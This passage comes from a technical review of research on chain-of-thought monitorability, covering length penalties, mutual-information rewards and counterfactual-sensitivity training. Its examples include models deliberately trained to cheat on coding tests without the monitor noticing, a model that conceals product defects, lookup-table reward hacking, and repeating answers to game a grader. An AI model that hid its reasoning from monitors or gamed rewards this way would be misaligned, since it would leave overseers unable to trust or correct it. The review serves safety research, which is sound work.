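With these rewards, GRPO would give advantages of +0.92, +0.46 and −1.39 however small α was, because the outcomes tie and dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. Arora and Zanette avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the other answers without dividing. Their advantages are about +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, and they shrink in proportion to α.

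After only 100 training steps, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used about half as many tokens as before on GSM8K with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy 1 point lower, and 16% fewer on the 2024 AIME with slightly higher accuracy. Token use fell most on the easiest problems, where long traces probably contained the most needless checking. But we can't tell from accuracy and length whether the model also stopped writing down steps that it still needed.

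Length penalties can also make training collapse. A likely cause is penalising the length of wrong answers as well as right ones. If every sampled answer to a hard question is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO reinforces the shortest one. The model then reasons less on hard questions and gets more of them wrong, which produces more groups with only wrong answers. Penalising length only in right answers avoids this, because all wrong answers get the same reward, 0. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that a method of this type, Short-RL, trained more stably, although it calls the reason an open question.

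The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other safeguards. Light-R1 limits the bonus for short correct answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. Another method adjusts the length penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. LCPO states a target length in the prompt and rewards the model for keeping to it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that length penalties usually lower accuracy mainly because of poor optimisation, not because the penalties are crude. They used the simplest penalty, cutting off responses at a fixed length, but changed how the algorithm normalises rewards, clips updates and selects samples. Responses became over 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with any earlier method they compared. So a length penalty need not ruin accuracy, but an accurate model with short traces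 could still be hard to monitor.

### Reasoning length and monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, is the full paper behind OpenAI's 2025 findings on reasoning length. It also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the number of tokens the models used for reasoning. On two sets of questions with planted hints, o3 became harder to monitor, probably because it was writing less about them.

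Guan and colleagues also examined the trade-off between model size and reasoning length. They trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. They then applied reinforcement learning to each model on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and tested it at many levels of reasoning effort so that they could compare large and small models at equal capability.

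The comparison produced the trade-off described earlier, in which a developer can replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort that is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Using that extra computation for longer reasoning from the large model would give slightly better capability but lower monitorability than the smaller model. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the small loss of capability.

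The size of this tax is uncertain. Guan and colleagues trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier. They used capability tests that resembled the training tasks and did not consider how much longer users would have to wait.

Asking a model for less reasoning is also different from training it to write less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests models trained this way, using the g-mean² score that Xiong and colleagues used. On a test of sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even though some traces were 70% shorter.

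The results were worse on medical questions that included a cue towards one answer. In one example, the original model named the cue as its reason, while the version trained for brevity gave clinical reasons for the same answer. A short trace has room to mention a cue, since this takes only a clause, but a length penalty rewards the model for dropping that clause if the answer stays the same without it.

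### Why a minimum length doesn't help

Even if short traces are harder to monitor, requiring a minimum length would not ensure that a reader can follow the reasoning. A model could meet the requirement by writing the sparse trace about the pens and then restating the question several times, and a reader would still not see how the model reached 150.

In one experiment, Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces quickly became much shorter, which explained most of the drop in monitorability. Their length then levelled off, but monitorability kept falling as some traces became single filler words such as "Weasel". A minimum length would not have required the additional words to be useful.

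Anthropic and Xiong et al. both found that longer traces are not reliably more transparent, even when training does not reward obfuscation. A better objective would reward the information in a trace, whatever its length.

### Mutual information between reasoning and output

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, it is

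I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

where H is entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has read only the prompt, and the second is what remains after they also read the reasoning.

Suppose a coding model cheats on half its tasks, and half its traces describe cheating. If the model is equally likely to cheat after either kind of trace, the mutual information is zero. If it cheats exactly when the trace describes cheating, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the trace reveals which of two equally likely outcomes occurs.

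Filler doesn't raise this quantity. If W is text added to the trace, then

I(O; Z, W | X) = I(O; Z | X) + I(O; W | X, Z)

The last term is zero if W reveals nothing further about the output, as with a restated question.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show that monitoring requires some mutual information but needs more than that. Let Y be the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt, and prove that

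gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

With information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), 0.005 nats about cheating can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Because Y depends on the output and the prompt, the information about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, and reading the reasoning can't help. But the left side can be large while I(Y; Z | X) is zero. For example, a trace might reveal which variable names the code will use but nothing about whether the code cheats.

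Even if the information is there, a real monitor may miss it, for which Anwar and colleagues give two causes. The monitor may misread what the reasoning implies about the output, for instance because the model writes in a private code. Or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as cheating. They expect the second problem to be more common for now, since current models are not very good at hiding messages in ordinary text.

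Mutual information also does not depend on what the traces mean. In the coding example, a model that cheats exactly when its trace sounds honest would again score 1 bit, even though a monitor that took the traces at face value would always be wrong.

### Rewarding a monitor's accuracy or mutual information

Anwar and colleagues compared two rewards based on this analysis. One uses a fixed monitor that reads the prompt and reasoning and judges whether the output cheats. The model earns +1 if the monitor is right and −1 if it is wrong. This reward needs correct labels for every output during training, so the researchers treat it as a benchmark for what training can achieve.

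The other reward needs no labels. For response i, with reasoning z_i and output o_i, the estimate of mutual information is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × (π(o_i | x, z_1) + … + π(o_i | x, z_n)))]

Here π(o_i | x, z_k) is the probability that the model would write output o_i after reasoning z_k, |o_i| is the length of the output, and n is the number of responses to the question. The reward is high if an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average trace. GRPO already samples several responses to each question, so the method needs no additional ones.

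The table shows the reward for the four traces about the pens. The probabilities are invented, and every output is a single number, so its length is 1.

| Trace | Its answer | Probability after its own reasoning | Average probability after all four traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 150 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse | 150 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| False | 150 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
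| Failed | 160 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.29 |

The failed trace gets by far the highest reward because it is the only one that makes 160 likely. The sparse trace gets almost as much as the complete one because the model can work out 150 without the written sums. If all four traces made 150 equally likely, every reward would be zero. So the formula doesn't directly reward correctness or complete working. Longer outputs such as programs vary more, which gives the formula more differences to measure, but only experiments can show whether using it improves reasoning.

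Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In coding, the model saw two of the three tests its program had to pass and could write code that worked only for those two. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number. In translating theorems into the formal language Lean, the checker accepted anything that compiled, including trivial statements. A separate model scored the final traces from 0 to 4 for completeness (coverage).

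| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task, plus a reward when the monitor sees no cheating | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both of these, plus mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Adding mutual information helped a great deal in coding and Lean, but made little difference to coverage in mathematics once the monitor reward was in place. It prevented cheating in mathematics, eliminated it in coding over the course of training, and reduced it in Lean. In coding and mathematics, the monitor's final accuracy was about the same as when the reward used correct labels.

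A model could try to earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA and, in some runs, told it how the grading worked. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces.

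Anwar and colleagues conclude that telling the model did not meaningfully change mutual information. But the estimate was 26% higher with that prompt than with the ordinary one, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. Repeating an answer may therefore raise the reward slightly, even though the reward compares it across traces. Models that learn how their graders work could exploit this more.

Rewarding mutual information may also have lowered accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the run rewarded for mutual information ended at 81.6%, versus 91.4% for a run rewarded only for the task. But runs whose prompt revealed the grading scheme reached 90% and 91.3%, so the gap may come from variation between runs.

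### Restoring compressed reasoning

The follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), uses mutual information in a separate training stage with no task reward. The first of its two changes to the objective gives all responses in the top quarter of a group the same capped reward, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative traces more informative. In every comparison, this worked better than raising the average.

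The other change is a limit on how far the model's outputs after a given trace may drift from those of the original model:

maximise the capped mutual information, subject to D(π_new(O | X, Z), π_old(O | X, Z)) ≤ ε

D is the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in the probability of an output. If two outputs start at 50% each and move to 60% and 40%, each probability changes by a fifth of its starting value, so D is 0.2² = 0.04. The limit makes it harder for the model to give existing traces new private meanings, but the model can still write different traces.

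To create compressed reasoning, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only if every sampled answer was right. The penalty was zero for answers up to the median length and rose to 1 for the longest. They measured monitorability as √(coverage × legibility), with another model scoring both from 0 to 4. The table gives results for ε = 1, with median length and monitorability measured on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

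| Model | Median tokens | Monitorability | GPQA accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| Compressed | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, then trained for mutual information | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% | 64.2% |
| Original, then trained for mutual information | 1,269 | 3.84 | 49.6% | 80.8% |

On GPQA, the additional stage recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80% of the savings in length, without reducing accuracy. Compression itself lowered AIME accuracy by 19 points, and the additional stage restored only about 5 of them, although Anwar and colleagues describe compression's effect on performance as slight.

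Since the restored traces are longer, part of the gain could come from undoing the compression. A rough baseline is to answer half of all questions with the original model and half with the compressed one, which would recover about 50% of the lost monitorability and keep about 50% of the savings, for a total of 100. The method beats this total in all four settings on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On GPQA, it recovers 56% of the lost monitorability and keeps 80% of the savings, for a total of 136. On AIME, it beats the baseline in only one of four settings, so on these problems it did little more than make the traces longer.

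### Restoring reasoning that hides cheating

Anwar and colleagues also began with a 7B coding model trained to cheat without the monitor noticing. It cheated in 86.3% of its responses, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those. Without the limit on drift, the new objective raised the share caught to 54.5%, but the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest responses. With a limit of ε = 0.4, the monitor caught 37.4% of cheating responses and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest ones, and the model solved 48.6% of tasks honestly, up from 11.2%.

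A model can raise mutual information by describing the cheating it already does (revelation) or by switching to honest reasoning and honest code (replacement). Most of the improvement here came from replacement. The cheating model solved 47.6% of tasks when it had to continue from the retrained model's reasoning, compared with 12% when it continued from its own. This is good evidence that the code depended on the written reasoning. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, so the retrained model did not generally disclose it.

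The results were better with a customer-service model that had learned, from documents about monitoring, to conceal product defects. It denied a defect in 24.5% of relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

### Effects on undamaged models

The benefits were smaller for models that had not been compressed or trained to hide anything. As the table above shows, training the original GPT-OSS-120B for mutual information raised its monitorability on GPQA by only 0.05 and made its traces 44% longer. The model had little room to improve because its score was already close to the maximum of 4.

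Monitors had more room to improve at predicting unsafe behaviour. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had two monitors predict from partial traces whether its response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points for both monitors on all three sets. A probe of the model's activations also improved and remained more accurate than the monitors, so the traces still omitted some of the information in the activations.

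They also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They cut each trace at intervals, sampled new continuations, and looked for stretches of text that changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA, the share of the original model's traces with at least one such stretch rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

On ethical questions with a cue towards one answer, that share rose from 24% to 32% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Its traces also grew from 35 sentences to 78, and the share of tested stretches that mattered fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. Anwar and colleagues chose to stop at step 50 after seeing that further training made the traces much wordier, with an average of 135 sentences by step 100. The reward doesn't penalise filler, although adding filler may not increase the reward.

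They also measured controllability, or how often the model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning. The original model did so 3.2% of the time. After adjusting for length, the rate was 6.1% for the compressed model and 6% or 7% after the additional stage, depending on ε. Training for mutual information therefore made little difference, but compression may have nearly doubled the rate.

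All the damaged models in these experiments were deliberately trained to be that way. The experiments don't show whether the method would repair failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or whether the improvement would survive further training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) is more targeted, using pairs of prompts with and without a planted influence. Its three training methods, one of which uses a monitor's judgements as a reward, generally improved monitorability, though by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor.

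### Giving the model fewer layers to think with

A mutual information objective rewards informative text but doesn't reduce how much a model can work out without writing. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes limiting that hidden computation. Even when an early layer is enough to predict the next token, the remaining layers still run, and they can prepare text that comes much later. If the model skipped those layers on easy tokens, it would have less opportunity to plan silently and might have to write down more of its reasoning.

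A smaller model would also have less hidden computation, but Karthik and colleagues argue that using reinforcement learning to make a small model as capable as a larger one would take far more computation than training the larger one. They also argue that some operations, such as recalling facts, are more efficient inside the network. They want the model to use its full depth only for tokens that need it.

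The design adds a small exit switch after every fifth layer. At each switch, the model stops at random with a learned probability. If it stops, the later layers change nothing, and the model predicts the next token from what it has computed so far.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns to reproduce the original model's text and to exit at layers where the prediction is already close to the final one. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards success on the task and penalises the average number of layers used. Developers set the weight on that penalty according to how much accuracy they are prepared to risk for more written reasoning.

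Karthik and colleagues tried the first stage on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. At their preferred setting, the model exited early on 47% of tokens but skipped only 6.4% of its layers on average, or fewer than two per token. GPT-5 rated the coherence of its answers to 50 school mathematics problems at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. At the most aggressive setting, the model skipped 22.4% of its layers, and the coherence rating fell to 1.1.

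These results show that the switches work, but skipping two layers still leaves plenty of hidden computation. The second stage, meant to apply much stronger pressure, was unfinished, and Karthik and colleagues had not yet seen the increase in written reasoning they expected. They also warn that the model might write filler that looks like reasoning, because each extra token gives it more computation. To check for this, they propose replacing words in the trace to test its causal importance.

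## Objectives that make the answer depend on the written reasoning

Limiting a model's hidden computation is an indirect way to make it use its chain of thought. Researchers have also tried the more direct approach of altering the written reasoning during training and penalising the model if its answer stays the same. This makes a training objective out of the tests that insert mistakes into the reasoning.

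Yu and colleagues used a version of this idea by adding CIR to the outcome reward. CIR relies on cutting the trace short, whereas editing a single symbol leaves the rest in place.

### Swapping an operator

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, propose a method called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR). It handles each training question in four steps:

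1. The model writes a trace T and an answer.
2. A small second network, the editor, changes one to three operators in the trace to make an altered trace T′. In arithmetic, for example, it might turn a minus into a plus.
3. A checking program confirms that T was valid and that T′ is not. If either check fails, the method skips the penalty for that question.
4. The model reads each trace and gives a probability for every possible answer. Training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart.

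The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log p(y* | T, x) − λ × KL(p(y | T, x) ‖ p(y | T′, x))

where x is the question and y* is the correct answer. The first term is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, like the divergence used in CIR, grows as two distributions move apart. Because the formula subtracts it, a model whose answer stays put after the edit has a higher loss.

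Suppose two models write the complete trace about the pens and give 150 a probability of 0.95. The editor then changes the second line to 180 + 30 = 150. One model still gives 150 a probability of 0.90, and for the other the probability falls to 0.20. With all other answers grouped together, the numbers are:

| Probability of 150 after the edit | Task loss | KL | Total loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
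| 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 0.20 | 0.051 | 1.342 | −0.620 |

Both models do equally well on the original question, but the second has a much lower loss because its answer responds to the edit.

Akter and colleagues mainly trained Llama-2-13B. They measured sensitivity as the share of correctly answered questions where editing the trace's logic changed the answer. The table compares CSR with ordinary fine-tuning and with a process reward model, which scores the correctness of each step. All figures are percentages.

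| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CSR | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, process reward | Sensitivity, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 22.4 | 52.3 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 78.1 | 77.2 | 25.1 | 49.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 76.8 | 76.1 | 19.8 | 47.9 | 82.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 70.8 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 67.3 |

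Sensitivity rose by 39 to 63 percentage points, while accuracy fell by less than one point on each benchmark. Running the model on a second trace for every question added a training overhead of 92.5%. A lighter version added only 8.7% and was almost as effective. It introduces the penalty after an initial period of ordinary training and applies it only to the last 30% of the operators and numbers in a trace.

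CSR trains directly for sensitivity, so a large rise is unsurprising, and results on edits not used in training are more telling. After training on edits to arithmetic operators, the model changed its answer on 71.4% of questions when the edit altered a comparison instead, against 12.3% for the ordinary model. The CSR model also kept its answer more often when PubMedQA traces were reworded without changing their meaning (86.2% of the time, against 65.8% for the ordinary model), so it had not simply become easier to disturb.

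The method works less well on text without clear operators. On Natural Questions, where the model has to find and cite passages, sensitivity rose only from 18.3% to 34.9%. The results also depend on the weight λ. On GSM8K, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 76.8% and sensitivity from 85.1% to 78.9%. Constrained training, which a later section covers, sets limits directly instead of requiring a fixed weight.

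Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text describes the gains in sensitivity for λ below 0.5 as minor, yet a table gives 78.3% at λ = 0.3, more than three times the ordinary model's score. The sensitivity of the lower-compute version on HotpotQA is 84.6% in one table and 80.5% in another. These discrepancies are too small to cancel the gains, but the exact size of the gains needs independent confirmation.

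A model could also satisfy CSR without using the trace to find the answer, because the loss depends on how far the answer moves but not on where it moves. The model could work out 150 silently, check the trace for mistakes, and give some other number whenever it found one. Its answer would be highly sensitive to edits even though the trace had played no part in producing 150.

Akter and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty prevents shortcuts, assuming that editing the trace leaves the shortcut's influence unchanged. A model that used its shortcut only when the trace looked sound would break that assumption. Akter and colleagues treat their theory as a guide to design, not a guarantee. Checking whether the new answer follows from the edited line would help. After the edit to the pens trace, a model whose answer depends on its written reasoning should move towards 180 + 30 = 210.

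### Blocking the direct path from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, May 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the model learns from it. Information in the prompt can reach the answer by two paths. On the direct path, the model works out the answer from the prompt, regardless of its written reasoning. On the mediated path, the prompt shapes the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. The outcome reward reinforces whichever path led to a right answer, so a model can learn to use the direct one.

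Jia and colleagues leave the sampling of responses as it is and intervene only when GRPO calculates how the model's parameters should change, in one of four ways:

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer cannot draw on the prompt through attention. |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt as usual, but learning cannot strengthen that connection. |
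| CoT Gradient | Only the computation at the trace's tokens can directly change the model's parameters. |
| FACT | Small, deliberately harmful disturbances make the model's representation of the prompt less reliable. |

For the complete trace about the pens, the update mask lets the model attend to "180 − 30 = 150" but not to the question while training makes the answer 150 more likely. Learning a direct link between the question and 150 would not help, so the parameters change in ways that improve the model's use of the trace. When the model later answers real questions, it can attend to both the question and the trace.

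To find out which path a model uses, Jia and colleagues calculate how strongly a small change to each token's representation would affect the answer. If g_t is that sensitivity for token t, then

prompt share = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over the prompt, trace and answer)

trace share = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum of g_t over the prompt, trace and answer)

A fall in the first share and a rise in the second suggest that the answer now depends more on the reasoning. To check these measures, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models, acting as judges, found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 54.3% for a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both shares ranked the two models in the same order as the judges, while a measure of how much the answer changed when the model could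 not see the trace ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, though, a measure that ranked them at random would match the judges half the time.

In the first training task, arithmetic problems came with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. Ordinary training taught Gemma 3 1B to follow the hint, but its traces seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear in the traces much more often. CoT Gradient also improved accuracy considerably on questions where the hint was wrong, so it partly stopped the model from relying on the hint.

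A trace counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted number. But when the professor's hint is correct, a model that solves the problem correctly will write that number even if it never refers to him. The higher rate is therefore better evidence that the traces now contain the answer than that the model discloses the hint's influence.

Jia and colleagues avoided this problem with another test, in which they changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace and compared how much each change shifted the answer. Changes to the prompt had a growing effect as ordinary training went on. With CoT Gradient and both masks, changes to the trace had about as much effect as changes to the prompt, or more. FACT also improved on ordinary training, but less consistently.

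In the next task, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that listed the visible test inputs with the right output for each. With every training method, the visible pass rate approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the reasoning traces almost never contained the lookup table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT did not stop the cheating, but they made it easier to catch because the table appeared in the traces far more often. The pattern was the same in a 12B model.

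The gradient mask did no better than ordinary training on this task, possibly because information from the prompt can reach the answer without passing through the words of the trace. As the model writes each token, its activations at that position take in information from the prompt. The model can draw on those activations when it writes the answer, even if the token is an ordinary word such as "therefore". All the methods leave this route open to some degree, so information that passes through the trace's token positions may not appear in its text.

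For this reason, Jia and colleagues' most useful measure may be how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when it receives only the words of the trace. CoT Gradient reduced that uncertainty on every task, so the words themselves became more informative.

The final task was ordinary mathematics. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test questions, which made this a better test of whether the effect carries over to new situations. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on questions without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But as training continued, the ordinary model became less likely to mention the hints it followed, while the CoT Gradient model's rate of explicit mentions held steady. They could not run either mask on this task because the resources needed to mask attention grow with the square of the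 text's length.

### Rewarding the tokens that the answer uses

The attention between the answer and the trace can also supply a reward. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, weaken the model's attention to every token in its trace, which makes the right answer less likely. They then adjust the attention over 200 small steps to make that answer likely again. The tokens whose attention has to recover are the ones that matter, which the researchers call salient. The reward for a trace is its average saliency, added to the outcome reward. (As printed, the formula gives the highest score when no token recovers, the reverse of this description, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.)

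Compared with training on the outcome alone, the reward cut the average trace from 187 to 104 tokens on GSM8K and from 240 to 130 on MMLU. The share of problems solved in four attempts hardly changed. On GSM8K, numbers and symbols made up a larger share of the text.

The traces get shorter because the score is an average, so a model can raise it by deleting any token that matters less than average. CIR has the opposite loophole, since filler at the start of a trace can raise the score. However, some of the deleted text may have been useful to a reader. Höth and colleagues warn that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which a model uses when it backtracks from a mistake. They consider saliency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they have not yet tested whether their traces became more faithful.

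### A reward for dependence that did not increase it

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested a reward for making the answer depend on the written reasoning. In their task, an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at only about 13% of these points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline.

The model tested was Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or answer immediately. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that rate fell to 23.2%, but the model stayed silent at 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken.

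Mendi and Bent then trained the reasoning model with GRPO and the reward

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if shortening the trace changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it seems to depend on the reasoning and 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two parts is sensible because it prevents a wrong decision from earning the bonus.

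The bonus made no measurable difference to the quality of the decisions. Mendi and Bent scored them with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and silence and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training for accuracy alone. It was 0.549 with a version of the bonus that used an empty trace for comparison, and 0.500 with a version that used half a trace. Scores from repeated runs of a single objective varied by at least this much. A model trained to decide immediately, without writing any reasoning, scored 0.620.

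More importantly, the bonus didn't increase the model's dependence on the content of its reasoning. Before training, cutting a trace in half changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Many of the changes were unrelated to the content of the missing text, because disrupting the reasoning pushed the model back towards its tendency to always speak. The changes alone therefore don't show that the model was using what it had written.

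The difference between the two figures, 40.3 − 27.7 = 12.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the content contributed. It shows how many decisions half a real trace preserved that filler did not. Mendi and Bent call this the dependence gap, and they measured it again in three training runs for each objective:

| Objective | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
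| Accuracy plus the bonus for dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

All six values are below the untrained model's 12.6 points. The average is 5.5 points higher with the bonus than without it, but the accuracy-only runs differ from one another by as much as 18 points. Comparing only the second run of each objective would suggest that the bonus was a great success, while comparing only the third runs would suggest the opposite. The bonus may have helped to stop dependence from falling during training, since its three runs are all positive and fairly close together, but three runs are too few to tell.

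Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to the reward itself, which the model receives if shortening the trace changes its decision, for whatever reason. The model can therefore earn the reward by learning to depend on whether a block of reasoning is present, without depending any more on what the block contains.

The bonus also partly rewarded silence rather than faithfulness. When the researchers disrupted the reasoning, nearly all the decisions that changed went from silence to speaking, so a correct decision to stay silent could easily earn the bonus, while a correct decision to speak rarely could.

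A weak training signal may also partly explain why the answer's dependence on the written reasoning didn't rise. In the original runs, all eight responses received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced this to about 3 in 16, but the decisions still didn't improve. Because that experiment was about decision quality, it doesn't rule out a weak signal as a cause of the result for dependence.

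Training did improve one measure: how often the reason for speaking given in the model's trace matched the correct category. The match rate was 37.8% before training, 42.5% after training for accuracy, and 47.4% with the bonus. This shows that the explanations described the conversation more accurately, but it doesn't show that they better reflected how the model decided. Even the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because two people who sorted a sample of the traces into these categories agreed only 38.3% of the time.

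### Separating format from content

Suppose four models each write a complete reasoning trace and then answer 150 to the question about the pens. The table shows what each would answer if its reasoning were changed. An answer of 90 represents a poor guess.

| What the model depends on | No reasoning | Neutral filler | Only the line "15 × 12 = 190" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the trace | 150 | 150 | 150 |
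| Any text in the space for reasoning | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| Text that looks like reasoning | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| The numbers in the trace | 90 | 90 | 160 |

A model's answer may depend on having any text before it, on having text that resembles reasoning, or on what the reasoning says. Rewarding the model for changing its answer when the reasoning is removed would reward all three kinds of dependence equally. Replacing the reasoning with filler instead would rule out the first kind but not the second. Only altering a number in the reasoning isolates the third, because it changes the content while keeping the length and style.

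Mendi and Bent's dependence gap is a step in this direction, but it credits only the first half of the trace, and the decision seems to form later. The researchers trained probes to predict the decision from the model's activations, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the trace, hardly better than a classifier given only the conversation (0.63). At the end of the trace, the score jumped to 0.98. So the gap may miss much of what the reasoning contributes. But the trace may state the decision outright by the end, in which case the probe could be picking up what the model has just written.

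A stricter control for this task would replace the whole trace with another of similar length and style. The replacement could come from a different conversation, or it could be the same trace with one fact reversed, so that "the group has accepted the wrong deadline" becomes "the group has accepted the right deadline". The model's decision should follow the new text if it uses the content, and stay the same if it only needs something that looks like reasoning. A training reward could use the same comparison and be given only when the decision moves in the direction the new text implies. Mendi and Bent likewise recommend that future rewards control for content, though they have not tried one.

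CSR meets part of this standard. Swapping a plus for a minus barely changes the format, so CSR's high sensitivity can't come merely from the model needing a block of text to be there. This may be why CSR seemed to succeed where the bonus in *Why2Speak* failed. But the two methods also differ in their tasks and training algorithms, and CSR's evaluation uses the same kind of edit as its training.

### When the model is right to ignore its reasoning

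Some edits should leave the answer unchanged. In an example from Akter and colleagues, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. The original trace reads 20 - 8 = 12. The editor changes only the sign, so the trace now reads 20 + 8 = 12. The ordinary model still answers 12, while the model trained with CSR answers 28. The researchers take the answer of 12 as proof that the ordinary model ignored the calculation.

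The ordinary model may have ignored its trace. It could also have used the fact that Jessie was spending money to correct the sign without writing the correction down. Or it could have copied the 12 that the editor left at the end of the line, in which case its answer did depend on the text. The answer of 28 is wrong, because Jessie started with 20 dollars and spent 8.

Pointing out the mistake and keeping the answer of 12 would be better than silently correcting it. CSR doesn't allow this because it measures the answer immediately after the altered trace. The RFEval score has a similar fault. An objective could avoid this by letting the model continue writing after the edit and waiving the penalty if the model identifies the error.

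Training a model never to correct itself silently could also lower its accuracy. If 5% of a model's traces contained a slip and it silently recovered from half of them, following every slip to its conclusion would lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. CSR lowered it by less than one point, so either such recoveries were rare or the model still made some of them. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one easily outvotes slips that occur in only one sample. Doing so more than made up for the loss on GSM8K, where CSR then scored 85.7% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.1%.

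What an unchanged answer shows also depends on the edit. Almost any model can detect that 20 + 8 is not 12, so an unchanged answer reveals little about whether it normally uses its reasoning. If the altered step is a multiplication that the model can't do without writing it down, it can't easily detect the error, so an unchanged answer suggests much more strongly that the model never used that step. Which steps are hard enough depends on the model, as Dhoot found when comparing how much different models needed to write out.

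### Dependence on text that a reader misunderstands

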